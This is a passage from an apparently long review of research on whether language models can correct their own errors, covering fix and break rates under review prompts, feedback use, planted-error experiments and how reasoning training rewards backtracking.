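| Model | SAT: fix / break | BBEH: fix / break | HLE: fix / break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 10% / 63% |
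| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / under 1% | 22% / 7% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / under 1% | 24% / 25% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / under 1% | 16% / 27% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.)

On SAT puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answer to a wrong one. If the puzzles were equally hard, it could not have done this by discarding answers at random and retrying, because some right answers would have become wrong. It might have done so by solving every puzzle again more carefully if some were easier than others, since it would get the easy ones right both times. Many SAT puzzles have several solutions, so seeing whether the model kept its original correct solutions could show whether it checked its answers or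 solved the puzzles again.

On HLE, the same model seems to have been mostly guessing again. It got 11% of the questions right at first. On review, it changed 77% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong answers, ending at 13.5%. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20%, a statistically significant gain, but picking at random among five options would also score 20%.

Strong models sometimes fixed at least as large a share of their errors as weak ones, even though their errors may be deeper. On SAT, the model with the lowest first-pass accuracy also had the lowest fix rate. Perhaps the depth of an error matters less when the model can test its answer one condition at a time.

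Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task are to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify gained more from review, with a correlation of 0.65. When a task had no clear standard, review could lead models to change their answers without good reason. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

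A September 2026 study by Zhang covered many more models, all with openly available weights. Asking models to review their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages. It lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 tests on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests inferring causes from correlations. Zhang also tested five versions of the request on BoolQ with eleven models. All five lowered average accuracy. When the request encouraged switching answers more strongly, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

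Yes-or-no questions are useful here because changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so the fix rate is the share of errors that the model changed. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B changed 35% of its wrong answers and 5.4% of its right ones, so it was more than six times as likely to revise an error. Its accuracy still fell because it had started with about eight right answers for every wrong one, and it fixed 122 errors but made 159 right answers wrong.

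This is hard to reconcile with the claim that revisions made without outside help are unrelated to where the errors are. Llama-3.1-70B might have been reacting to difficult passages, where errors are more common, rather than to the errors themselves. But a reaction to difficulty would still be a usable warning sign, and people's feelings of rightness depend on similar cues.

Wan and colleagues retested methods from 2023 on later models. One task was the Game of 24, in which a model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their percentages correspond to 98 puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 83 at first. Self-Refine then fixed 5 of its 15 errors but broke 37 right answers, leaving it at 52%. GPT-4o solved only 17 at first, and Self-Refine fixed 27 of its errors and broke 11 right answers. Both models had a fix rate of 33%, and GPT-4o's break rate was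 higher (65% versus 45%), yet GPT-4o gained 16 points while DeepSeek-R1 lost 33.

Wan and colleagues' own method had the model describe the problem's variables and constraints before trying again. With it, the small model GPT-4o-mini improved from 39% to 88% on the same game, with a fix rate of 83% and a break rate of 5%. This may not count as reviewing an answer, because the method replaces the critique with a fresh analysis of the problem. As with Self-Refine's writing task, it would help to know how well the model does if it gets the analysis before its first attempt.

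The Game of 24 results seem to conflict with those on SAT puzzles, since a proposed solution takes seconds to check and DeepSeek-R1 should have had little trouble recognising its right answers. One explanation is that some of the answers marked wrong after the review were still right but no longer in a form that the scoring program accepted.

### Answers that only change format

One of Wan and colleagues' own results suggests that this happens. They also tested a method in which the model reviews its answer against a checklist. With this method, the reasoning model o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to 0%. The model probably put its revised answers in the wrong format, since it is hard to believe that it became unable to solve every puzzle it had just solved.

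The opposite can happen too. Suppose a scoring program can't read 20 of 100 answers because the model ran out of space or left out the final line. If the review makes 15 of them readable and right, accuracy rises by 15 points, although the model may not have corrected any reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = change among answers readable both times + gains from answers that became readable − losses from answers that became unreadable

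They applied this analysis to Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and to Gemma-4-12B. When many first answers were unreadable, changes in readability accounted for more of the total change than changes among readable answers did. With the same model and task, review looked harmful when the request tended to cut answers short, but helpful once the request was repaired. Among readable answers, review had almost no effect on models with 4 billion parameters or more. The smallest models changed their answers much more often, usually for the worse.

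Chen and colleagues also ran five tests on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points, but answers that were readable both times contributed exactly zero to the change in all five tests. They caution that these tests had less statistical power than the main ones. Some of what they count as format also goes beyond presentation, because a model that ran out of space may use the second attempt to finish its calculation, which may be useful but does not correct an error.

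The largest gain in Zhang's detailed results probably has a similar cause. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, with a fix rate of 35% and a break rate of 19%. A slightly older model of the same size started at 71.0% in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so something other than arithmetic must have lowered the newer model's initial score.

Some of Zhang's other results suggest real improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, fixed 48% of its errors on GSM8K and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 86.1%. The people in Tao and colleagues' study improved by about as much from a similar starting point, though on different maths questions. But if some of the model's first answers were cut short, as often happened to Phi-4-reasoning-plus in Zhang's study, its true fix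 rate was lower.

A model can also avoid making correct answers wrong by never revising its answers. Zhang asked OLMo-3-7B to mark whether to keep or change each of its GSM8K answers. The model had answered 533 of 1,319 questions correctly, and the same 533 were correct after the review. The program recorded no decision to change any of the wrong answers.

### Making the same error again

Most of these tasks have a single right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a task with many possible answers and strict rules. They asked models to write trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, each with one right answer and a tempting wrong one, without copying any from the published tests. The eight models included GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, which were leading models in early or mid-2025 but are now several generations old.

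Three of the eight models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the questions. The researchers then told each model which of its questions had failed, had it explain the failures and write itself advice, and asked it to replace the failed questions. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, a fix rate of about 27%. There was no break rate, because models replaced only the failed questions. The models fixed about 13% of their failures when they had to invent questions and 44% when they could adapt existing puzzles.

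When a replacement also failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time. Most failures fell into a few categories, so two unrelated failures would often match by chance, and the 85% rate alone doesn't show that the models learned nothing from their own advice. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance rate at 75% by shuffling the failures. The shuffling also mixed failures from different models, so part of the 10-point difference may exist only because each model has its own usual way of failing.

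The models' reflections added little, which is a better reason to doubt them. Asking a model for a replacement worked about as well as first having it write itself instructions or keywords. Only having it write an explanation of the failure did somewhat better, and the difference was unclear in six of the eight models. The reasoning models had no advantage either. In the scores for individual models, they and the other models both gained about 22 points on average.

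In one failure, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in number every day. It noted that it must not copy from the published tests but wrongly claimed that the riddle was not in them. After reflecting on the failure, it defended the riddle again and resubmitted it. The error is a mistake in the psychologists' sense, because o4-mini followed the rule as it understood the facts. But Weatherhead and colleagues say that models can list the published questions when asked. If so, o4-mini failed to use knowledge it had, just as people do when they accept 10 cents as the price of the ball.

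### When the feedback is right

A model given reliable feedback doesn't have to detect the error itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers deliberately spoiled some responses and had models improve them with or without a user's comment on the problem. A large model resolved 86% of the problems without the comment and 96% with it. A small model resolved 43% without it and 78% with it, so it still failed to fix more than a fifth of the problems it was told about.

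Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how much of this remaining error came from the models themselves. They gave three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

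Detailed feedback helped much more than just saying that an answer was wrong. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME from about 47% to 73%, though AIME has only 30 questions a year. But much of the remaining error came from models failing to use good feedback. Another model judged that Claude 3.7 had received clear and accurate feedback but failed to use it on 63% to 100% of the problems it left unsolved, depending on the task.

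Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but on hard questions the model may lack the knowledge to use the feedback. A student who learns that the third line of her proof is wrong may still be unable to prove the theorem. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for failures on multiple-choice questions, because crossing out each rejected option would guarantee the right answer within four attempts if there are four options. The models often kept returning to the same one or two. Results improved when a program drew 25 answers and discarded any that the model had already tried, so repetition alone caused some of the failures. The models' confidence in their first answers did not predict which errors they would fail to fix.

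*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which the feedback makes the remedy obvious. In one, a model has to write a text that has an exact number of words and includes certain phrases. A program reports how many words to add or cut and which phrases are missing, and the model can revise the text up to eight times. The other tasks set rules about which words to use or avoid, where to put them and how many sentences to write.

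This September 2026 study includes models close to the current frontier. Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, in 17.4%. These figures include first drafts that were already right, so they do not measure how often the models fixed errors. But better first drafts do not explain all the differences. When Llama 3.1 8B revised drafts that Qwen3 14B had written for the word-count task, it succeeded with 84.6% of them, while Qwen3 14B succeeded with 15.8% of the same drafts.

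Size alone does not explain the differences either, since Llama 3.1 8B also did slightly better overall than the 70-billion-parameter model in its family. Some models hardly reacted to the feedback. When the program asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more, its median change in length was zero. In 79–90% of the failed cases, depending on the kind of task, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly.

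Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the record of past failures keeps a model stuck. They took word-count cases in which Llama 3.1 8B had begun to repeat itself and deleted the earlier conversation, leaving only the current draft and the feedback on it. The model became 42 percentage points more likely to write something new on its next try, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%.

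Many models therefore cannot use correct feedback, but the best recent ones can, at least when they are told exactly what to change. However, counting words is much easier than competition mathematics, so we cannot infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score how well it would use a hint about a faulty proof.

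## Experiments that plant errors in a model's own reasoning

A model that leaves an error in its answer may lack the knowledge to correct it, like Reason's junior doctor, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it, as o4-mini seems to have done on the lily pad problem. These causes are hard to tell apart when the error is the model's own, because many such errors occur where its knowledge is weakest. Some researchers therefore plant a false step in the model's output, preferably on a problem the model can solve, and let it continue as if the step were its own. They know exactly where the error is, so they don't need judges like those in Samanta and colleagues' study, who often disagreed.

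### The same error from the user and from the model

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The benchmark, which Tsui revised in 2026, has three sets of errors. One contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as that C is the letter after A. Another contains 1,313 GSM8K problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 introduced into the solution, and the third contains 448 faulty solutions that language models had really produced. Tsui then compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each position:

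blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply)/(accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A score of 0 means it makes no difference whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own reply, and a score of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. On the GSM8K problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, or 97.1%. Across the three sets, 14 open non-reasoning models averaged 64.5%. Two closed models did somewhat better, with Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%.

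The blind spot is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a model corrects errors overall. On the real faulty solutions, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 88.9%, but it got only 18.1% of the problems right even when the error came from the user.

Lack of knowledge cannot explain the results on the trivial questions. Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7% of them right when the user had given the wrong answer, but only 42.7% when the wrong answer was in its own reply. It did better on the much harder GSM8K problems, at 65.5%. Part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop after a short answer because it looks finished. In Tsui's illustration, a model whose reply says that 1 + 1 is 3 ends the reply there. When the user makes the error, the model has to write something, and it can work out the answer from scratch. Tsui scores only the final answer, so the model gets credit even if it ignored the user's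 error.

Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which fits this explanation. On the GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% achieved when the error came from the user. "But" and "However" raised accuracy to about 60%. "Wait" keeps the model from stopping, and in human writing it often comes just before a correction.

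But every answer in this benchmark is wrong, so it can't measure a break rate. Adding the same word after right answers might lead the models to change some of them to wrong ones, as requests for a review often do. Tsui's result shows that the models can correct many of these errors when prompted to recheck, but not that they can tell when to recheck, because Tsui decided that for them.

### What changes the blind spot

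Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because most of the examples that developers use to teach models to answer questions contain no corrections. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0% across the three sets. On the GSM8K problems, the model's accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the improvement probably did not come only from learning more arithmetic.

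Part of the reduction came from a drop in accuracy after the user's errors, from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems, which makes the ratio look better. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spot would have ended at about 44% instead of 34.7%.

Tsui also examined the activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads each token, in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations for an error in the model's reply and those for the same error in the user's message. Subtracting this difference from Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed its own error made them more like its activations for a user's error, and raised its accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect, and a change in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to zero. "Wait" hardly moved the models' activations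 in this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, got 91.6% of the GSM8K problems right after its own errors and 88.9% after the user's. Qwen3-14B provides a better comparison because it can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Its average accuracy after its own errors was 84.3% with a trace and 11.7% without one, but adding "Wait" raised the second figure to 86.8%. The model could therefore correct its own errors, but mostly did not unless it wrote a trace or Tsui prompted it.

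### Correcting a claim and saying that it was wrong

Models object more readily to a claim that seems to come from elsewhere, just as people in Trouche's experiment often rejected their own arguments when they thought a stranger had made them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted false claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 in models' reasoning and kept the cases in which the model did not object. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory.

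Attributing the claim to an outside source raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. With the most effective source, GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 53% to 93%. Each combination had only 30 tasks, but the effects are large. Repetition alone doesn't explain them, because repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points.

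However, the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. When Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers, giving the claim an outside source made no significant difference. A request for an audit may work much like Tsui's "Wait", by getting the model to calculate again wherever the claim appears. Logan and Crump's typists also reacted to errors they did not report. A silent repair leaves the false claim in the reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who needs more than the answer.

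In another test, where the false claim appeared in only one place, its source had a larger effect on the answers. On problems it had solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, and from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. But adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

### Errors halfway through a solution

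In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error into this opening, for instance by moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The first model had to finish the solution from the altered opening, which left it no easy place to stop. The table shows each model's accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

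| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
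| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Silver and colleagues describe the self-correction they found as robust, even in models without special training for long reasoning. That description fits DeepSeek-R1, but the two large models without that training lost more than half of their accuracy on GSM8K, and the small ones lost nearly all of it.

Still, the large ordinary models recovered from many errors. In one problem, overtime pays 1.2 times the regular rate, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave a different figure and switched to 1.2. At most a small share of the planted errors were harmless, since Command R7B got only 8.8% of the GSM8K problems right when all seven models continued from the same openings containing errors. Llama 3.3 70B got 46.4% right.

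These results are more favourable than Tsui's, even for the same model. Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 27.5% of the errors that Tsui planted in its replies to GSM8K problems. Tsui checked that those errors led to wrong answers, so the planted solution may have looked nearly finished. When the error appears after 100 tokens, the model usually still has most of its work to do and can compare the corrupted number with the question.

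QwQ, one of the reasoning models, got 66.4% of the GSM8K problems right when it continued from its own spoiled opening, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's checking depends on continuing in its own style. DeepSeek-R1 did almost equally well in both cases.

### Reasoning models that begin with the wrong thoughts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that reasoning models were often not good at recovering from planted errors, although Tsui's results suggest they should be. They tested smaller models that imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding. They began each model's reasoning trace with one of four kinds of text: uninformative rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning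 about a slightly altered version of the question, or an incorrect solution.

When asked to judge such text instead of continuing it, the models were good at recognising most of it as unhelpful. The larger ones recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly. They were much worse at recognising incorrect solutions, but the instructions also told them not to solve the question themselves, which probably made errors harder to detect.

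Recognising unhelpful text did not enable the models to recover from it. Every kind of unhelpful text lowered their accuracy when placed at the start of their own reasoning, by as much as 92% in relative terms. When the inserted text was the first tenth of a piece of irrelevant reasoning, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. In two other model families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse.

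Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures on these short irrelevant openings. In 28, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. It stopped to re-evaluate its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but checked only the steps within that line and did not notice it was answering the wrong question. William James's absent-minded diners went wrong in a similar way, because each step followed naturally from the one before.

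Prompting helped less than in Tsui's experiment. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after an incorrect solution or a full solution to the altered question. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy in these cases. A general instruction to look out for mistakes made almost no difference.

### Why the results differ

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used several of the same models, which makes it possible to narrow down the reasons. They had nine open reasoning models solve each problem, then cut the correct traces at points between 10% and 90% of the way through. They changed the last step before the cut and had the model continue from there eight times. Some changes introduced a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, while others inserted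 random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated line of reasoning.

A model counted as having recovered if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. Most of the models recovered almost every time. The two strongest did so more than 99% of the time, even after five wrong steps were planted with some of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model did worst, and changes early in the reasoning did more harm than later ones.

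Some of the models were the same in both studies, so the difference from Yang and colleagues' results must come largely from the errors and where they were inserted. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and they usually changed just one step, whereas Yang and colleagues inserted as much as a whole wrong solution, including a final answer.

Position seems to matter most for irrelevant reasoning, which both studies tested. Yang and colleagues put the irrelevant reasoning at the very start, while in the newer study the model had already written a correct beginning that it could return to. One model in the newer study followed a tangent about biased facial recognition for a few steps, then wrote that it had gone off track and went back to its problem about a two-digit number. Adding "Wait" after irrelevant reasoning raised recovery on logic problems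 by 20.5 points early in the trace and by 6.7 points near the end.

The kind of error matters because a model can check a wrong multiplication on the spot, while a sound solution to the wrong question contains no step that looks wrong. Allwood's students had the same difficulty when they chose the wrong formula. So a reasoning model will usually recover from one bad step in work it has begun well, but it may not recover if the trace was wrong from the start. Ordinary models often fail to recover even from one bad step, particularly small models and those that can end their reply.

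### Noticing the error or ignoring the trace

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without detecting it, by solving the problem independently of the reasoning trace. This is most likely on easy problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) controls for this well by hiding the question, so that the model has only the corrupted trace to work from.

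Von Recum and colleagues provide some evidence that models react to planted errors. They had a language model mark which of the 20 sentences after an insertion expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after an inserted wrong step or noise, but much less after an inserted correct step. Another model had written both the correct and the wrong steps, so unfamiliar style alone does not explain the difference. This suggests that the models have some way of monitoring whether a step is right.

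The monitoring nevertheless depends surprisingly heavily on wording. When the researchers paraphrased the trace without changing its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%. The models continued in this more assertive style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors with confident wording carried through in 36.8% of cases. Critics could fairly say that a person who understood the problem would not stop checking because someone had reworded her notes, although a confident tone can probably make people less careful too.

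Recovering from a wrong step also lengthened the remaining reasoning, by 9% to 32% of the original trace's length in eight of the nine models. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph, which should be easier to dismiss, added at least 53% in every model and 665% in the smallest.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Most planted errors resemble slips more than mistakes. A model that reliably gets 5 × 16 right would give 96 a low probability, so a planted 96 is much like an unlucky sample, and the model has a good chance of correcting it. After a real mistake, rechecking may only confirm the error. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that, for this kind of reason, their planted errors may be artificially easy to correct.

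To compare planted errors with ones models actually make, Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 9.9% of cases on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 65.2% for errors planted in GSM8K solutions. Leaving out the hardest problems raised the 9.9% only to 12.4%.

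When errors are natural, therefore, most failures that would look like unused knowledge in the planted-error tests may come from a lack of knowledge, or at least a much deeper confusion. Tsui regards 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, since a different presentation might have led them to catch more. But a model that detected nothing and simply answered again would also get a few right by luck. The sample is also unfavourable to the models because it leaves out every error they corrected while writing.

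*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looks for failures within a model's reasoning. When the reasoning on MATH-500 contained at least one detected failure, reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. This supports the finding that reasoning models recover better, but 40.8% is far below the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues saw after planting errors in problems the models could solve. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, ordinary models did better, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for reasoning models.

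An error that a model makes on its own may be hard to repair even when it can be detected. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict from models' internal states whether the models' reasoning was wrong, but could not use that signal to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes that stronger models make deeper errors. If so, planted slips will become less representative of models' own errors as the models improve.

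Silver and colleagues suggest planting wrong steps that the model itself considers probable. These would be closer to real mistakes, and researchers would still know where each error was. The strongest models are hard to test this way, because commercial services often hide the probabilities and most do not let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the strongest models in these experiments, dates from May 2025, so its failures to correct trivial errors may not be typical of leading models in late 2026.

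## What reasoning traces show about self-correction

Reasoning models recovered from planted errors more often than ordinary models did, and their traces seem to show how. The traces are full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check that", often followed by a second calculation. If these phrases mark real corrections, training has given models something like the habit of self-correction that critics say they lack. The phrases could also be a style that models picked up because it tends to accompany right answers.

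### How training can reward backtracking

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 models with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

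Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

This can teach a model to backtrack without anyone showing it how. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts start well and succeed, while 40 begin with a wrong step. In 36 of those 40, the model carries on and fails. In the other four, it writes "wait" and starts again, and two of them succeed. After a wrong start, backtracking works half the time and carrying on never works, so training makes the model more likely to backtrack instead of carrying on.

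However, the reward raises the probability of everything in a successful attempt, including the wrong step that the model retracted and any "wait" that led nowhere. A successful attempt gets the same reward whether the model corrected a wrong step or avoided it, and the model can also raise its average reward by avoiding wrong steps.

DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, without first giving it worked examples of long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that during training the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, its traces grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps. In one trace, while solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, it stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives can develop such strategies by itself.

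The trace is not a very convincing example of self-correction. Before the interruption, the model had correctly derived x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, so it had no error to catch. Afterwards it squared both sides of the equation again, and the published excerpt ends before it reaches an answer.

Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, found similar phrases in models before any reinforcement learning, and the reflection often didn't improve the answer. This fits the example of the 100 attempts, because training can make backtracking more common only if the model already backtracks sometimes. Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations of backtracking, but the model has probably already read many in human writing.

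### Training correction directly

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for correcting its own answers. The model answers a question twice, with no feedback in between. If only right answers earned a reward, it could give its best answer first and repeat it. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both answers together, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

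Before this training, a Gemini model lowered its accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4% by reviewing its answers. After the training, reviewing raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of a review improved by 15.6 percentage points, from −11.2 to +4.4. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it improved by 9.1 points.

Most of the improvement on MATH, 14.4 of the 15.6 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. After training, the model did this to 2% of its right answers, down from 30%, and corrected about 15% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%. If it had simply become less willing to change its answers, it should have corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones too. It was about six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the questions were equally hard and the model discarded answers at random, then tried again with the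 same chance of success, that ratio would be only 1.5 at 60% accuracy. Either the model had learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones, or its second attempts were much better than its first.

### What happens after the first answer

In SCoRe, the model gives an answer and is then asked for another. Reasoning models often work out an answer and then go on to check it within a single trace. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that offered a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 answers it marked in a sample of 100 traces. Kang and colleagues count the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

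More than 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer or another right one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to average accuracy.

The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because a reflection cannot correct an answer that is already right. The 100 traces in the sample contained 426 answers, and so about 326 reflections. If the first answer is right in 80 of 100 such traces and the model corrects four of the other 20, it fixes 20% of its wrong first answers, even though only 1.2% of the reflections are corrective.

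Real fix rates may be about that high. To save computation, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had produced its first answer and stop it from reasoning further. The table compares Qwen3-8B's accuracy with and without this interruption. The last column shows the share of errors that disappeared when Qwen3-8B could continue.

| Questions | Stopped at first answer | Full trace | Errors removed |
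|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC (competition) | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Olympiad Bench (competition) | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |

These shares are probably somewhat too high, since the detector could stop a trace too early. Using it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.8 points on average, while reflection raised the score of each of the eight models by at most 3.5 points. The model still seems to have corrected a substantial minority of its wrong first answers. The people in Tao and colleagues' study corrected at least 29% of theirs, though they answered different questions and had a separate chance to review their answers.

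Letting Qwen3-8B continue past its first answer took about 4,500 more tokens per problem, or 43% more than stopping it there. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. This pattern is consistent with checking whenever checking is easy, but not with checking in response to a suspected error.

Kang and colleagues' method cannot detect repairs that a model makes before its first answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's traces averaged 18,962 tokens, or 13,517 when the program stopped them at the first answer, so about 70% of the text came before the part that Kang and colleagues examined for corrections. If a model tried a method, found a contradiction and switched to another, they would still count the result as its first try.

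In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models usually recovered from wrong steps planted in the middle of their traces, which shows that such early repairs can happen. Kang and colleagues' title is accurate in the sense that models reach most of their final accuracy by the first complete answer, but a model may have made many corrections before giving that answer.

### Changes of course along the way

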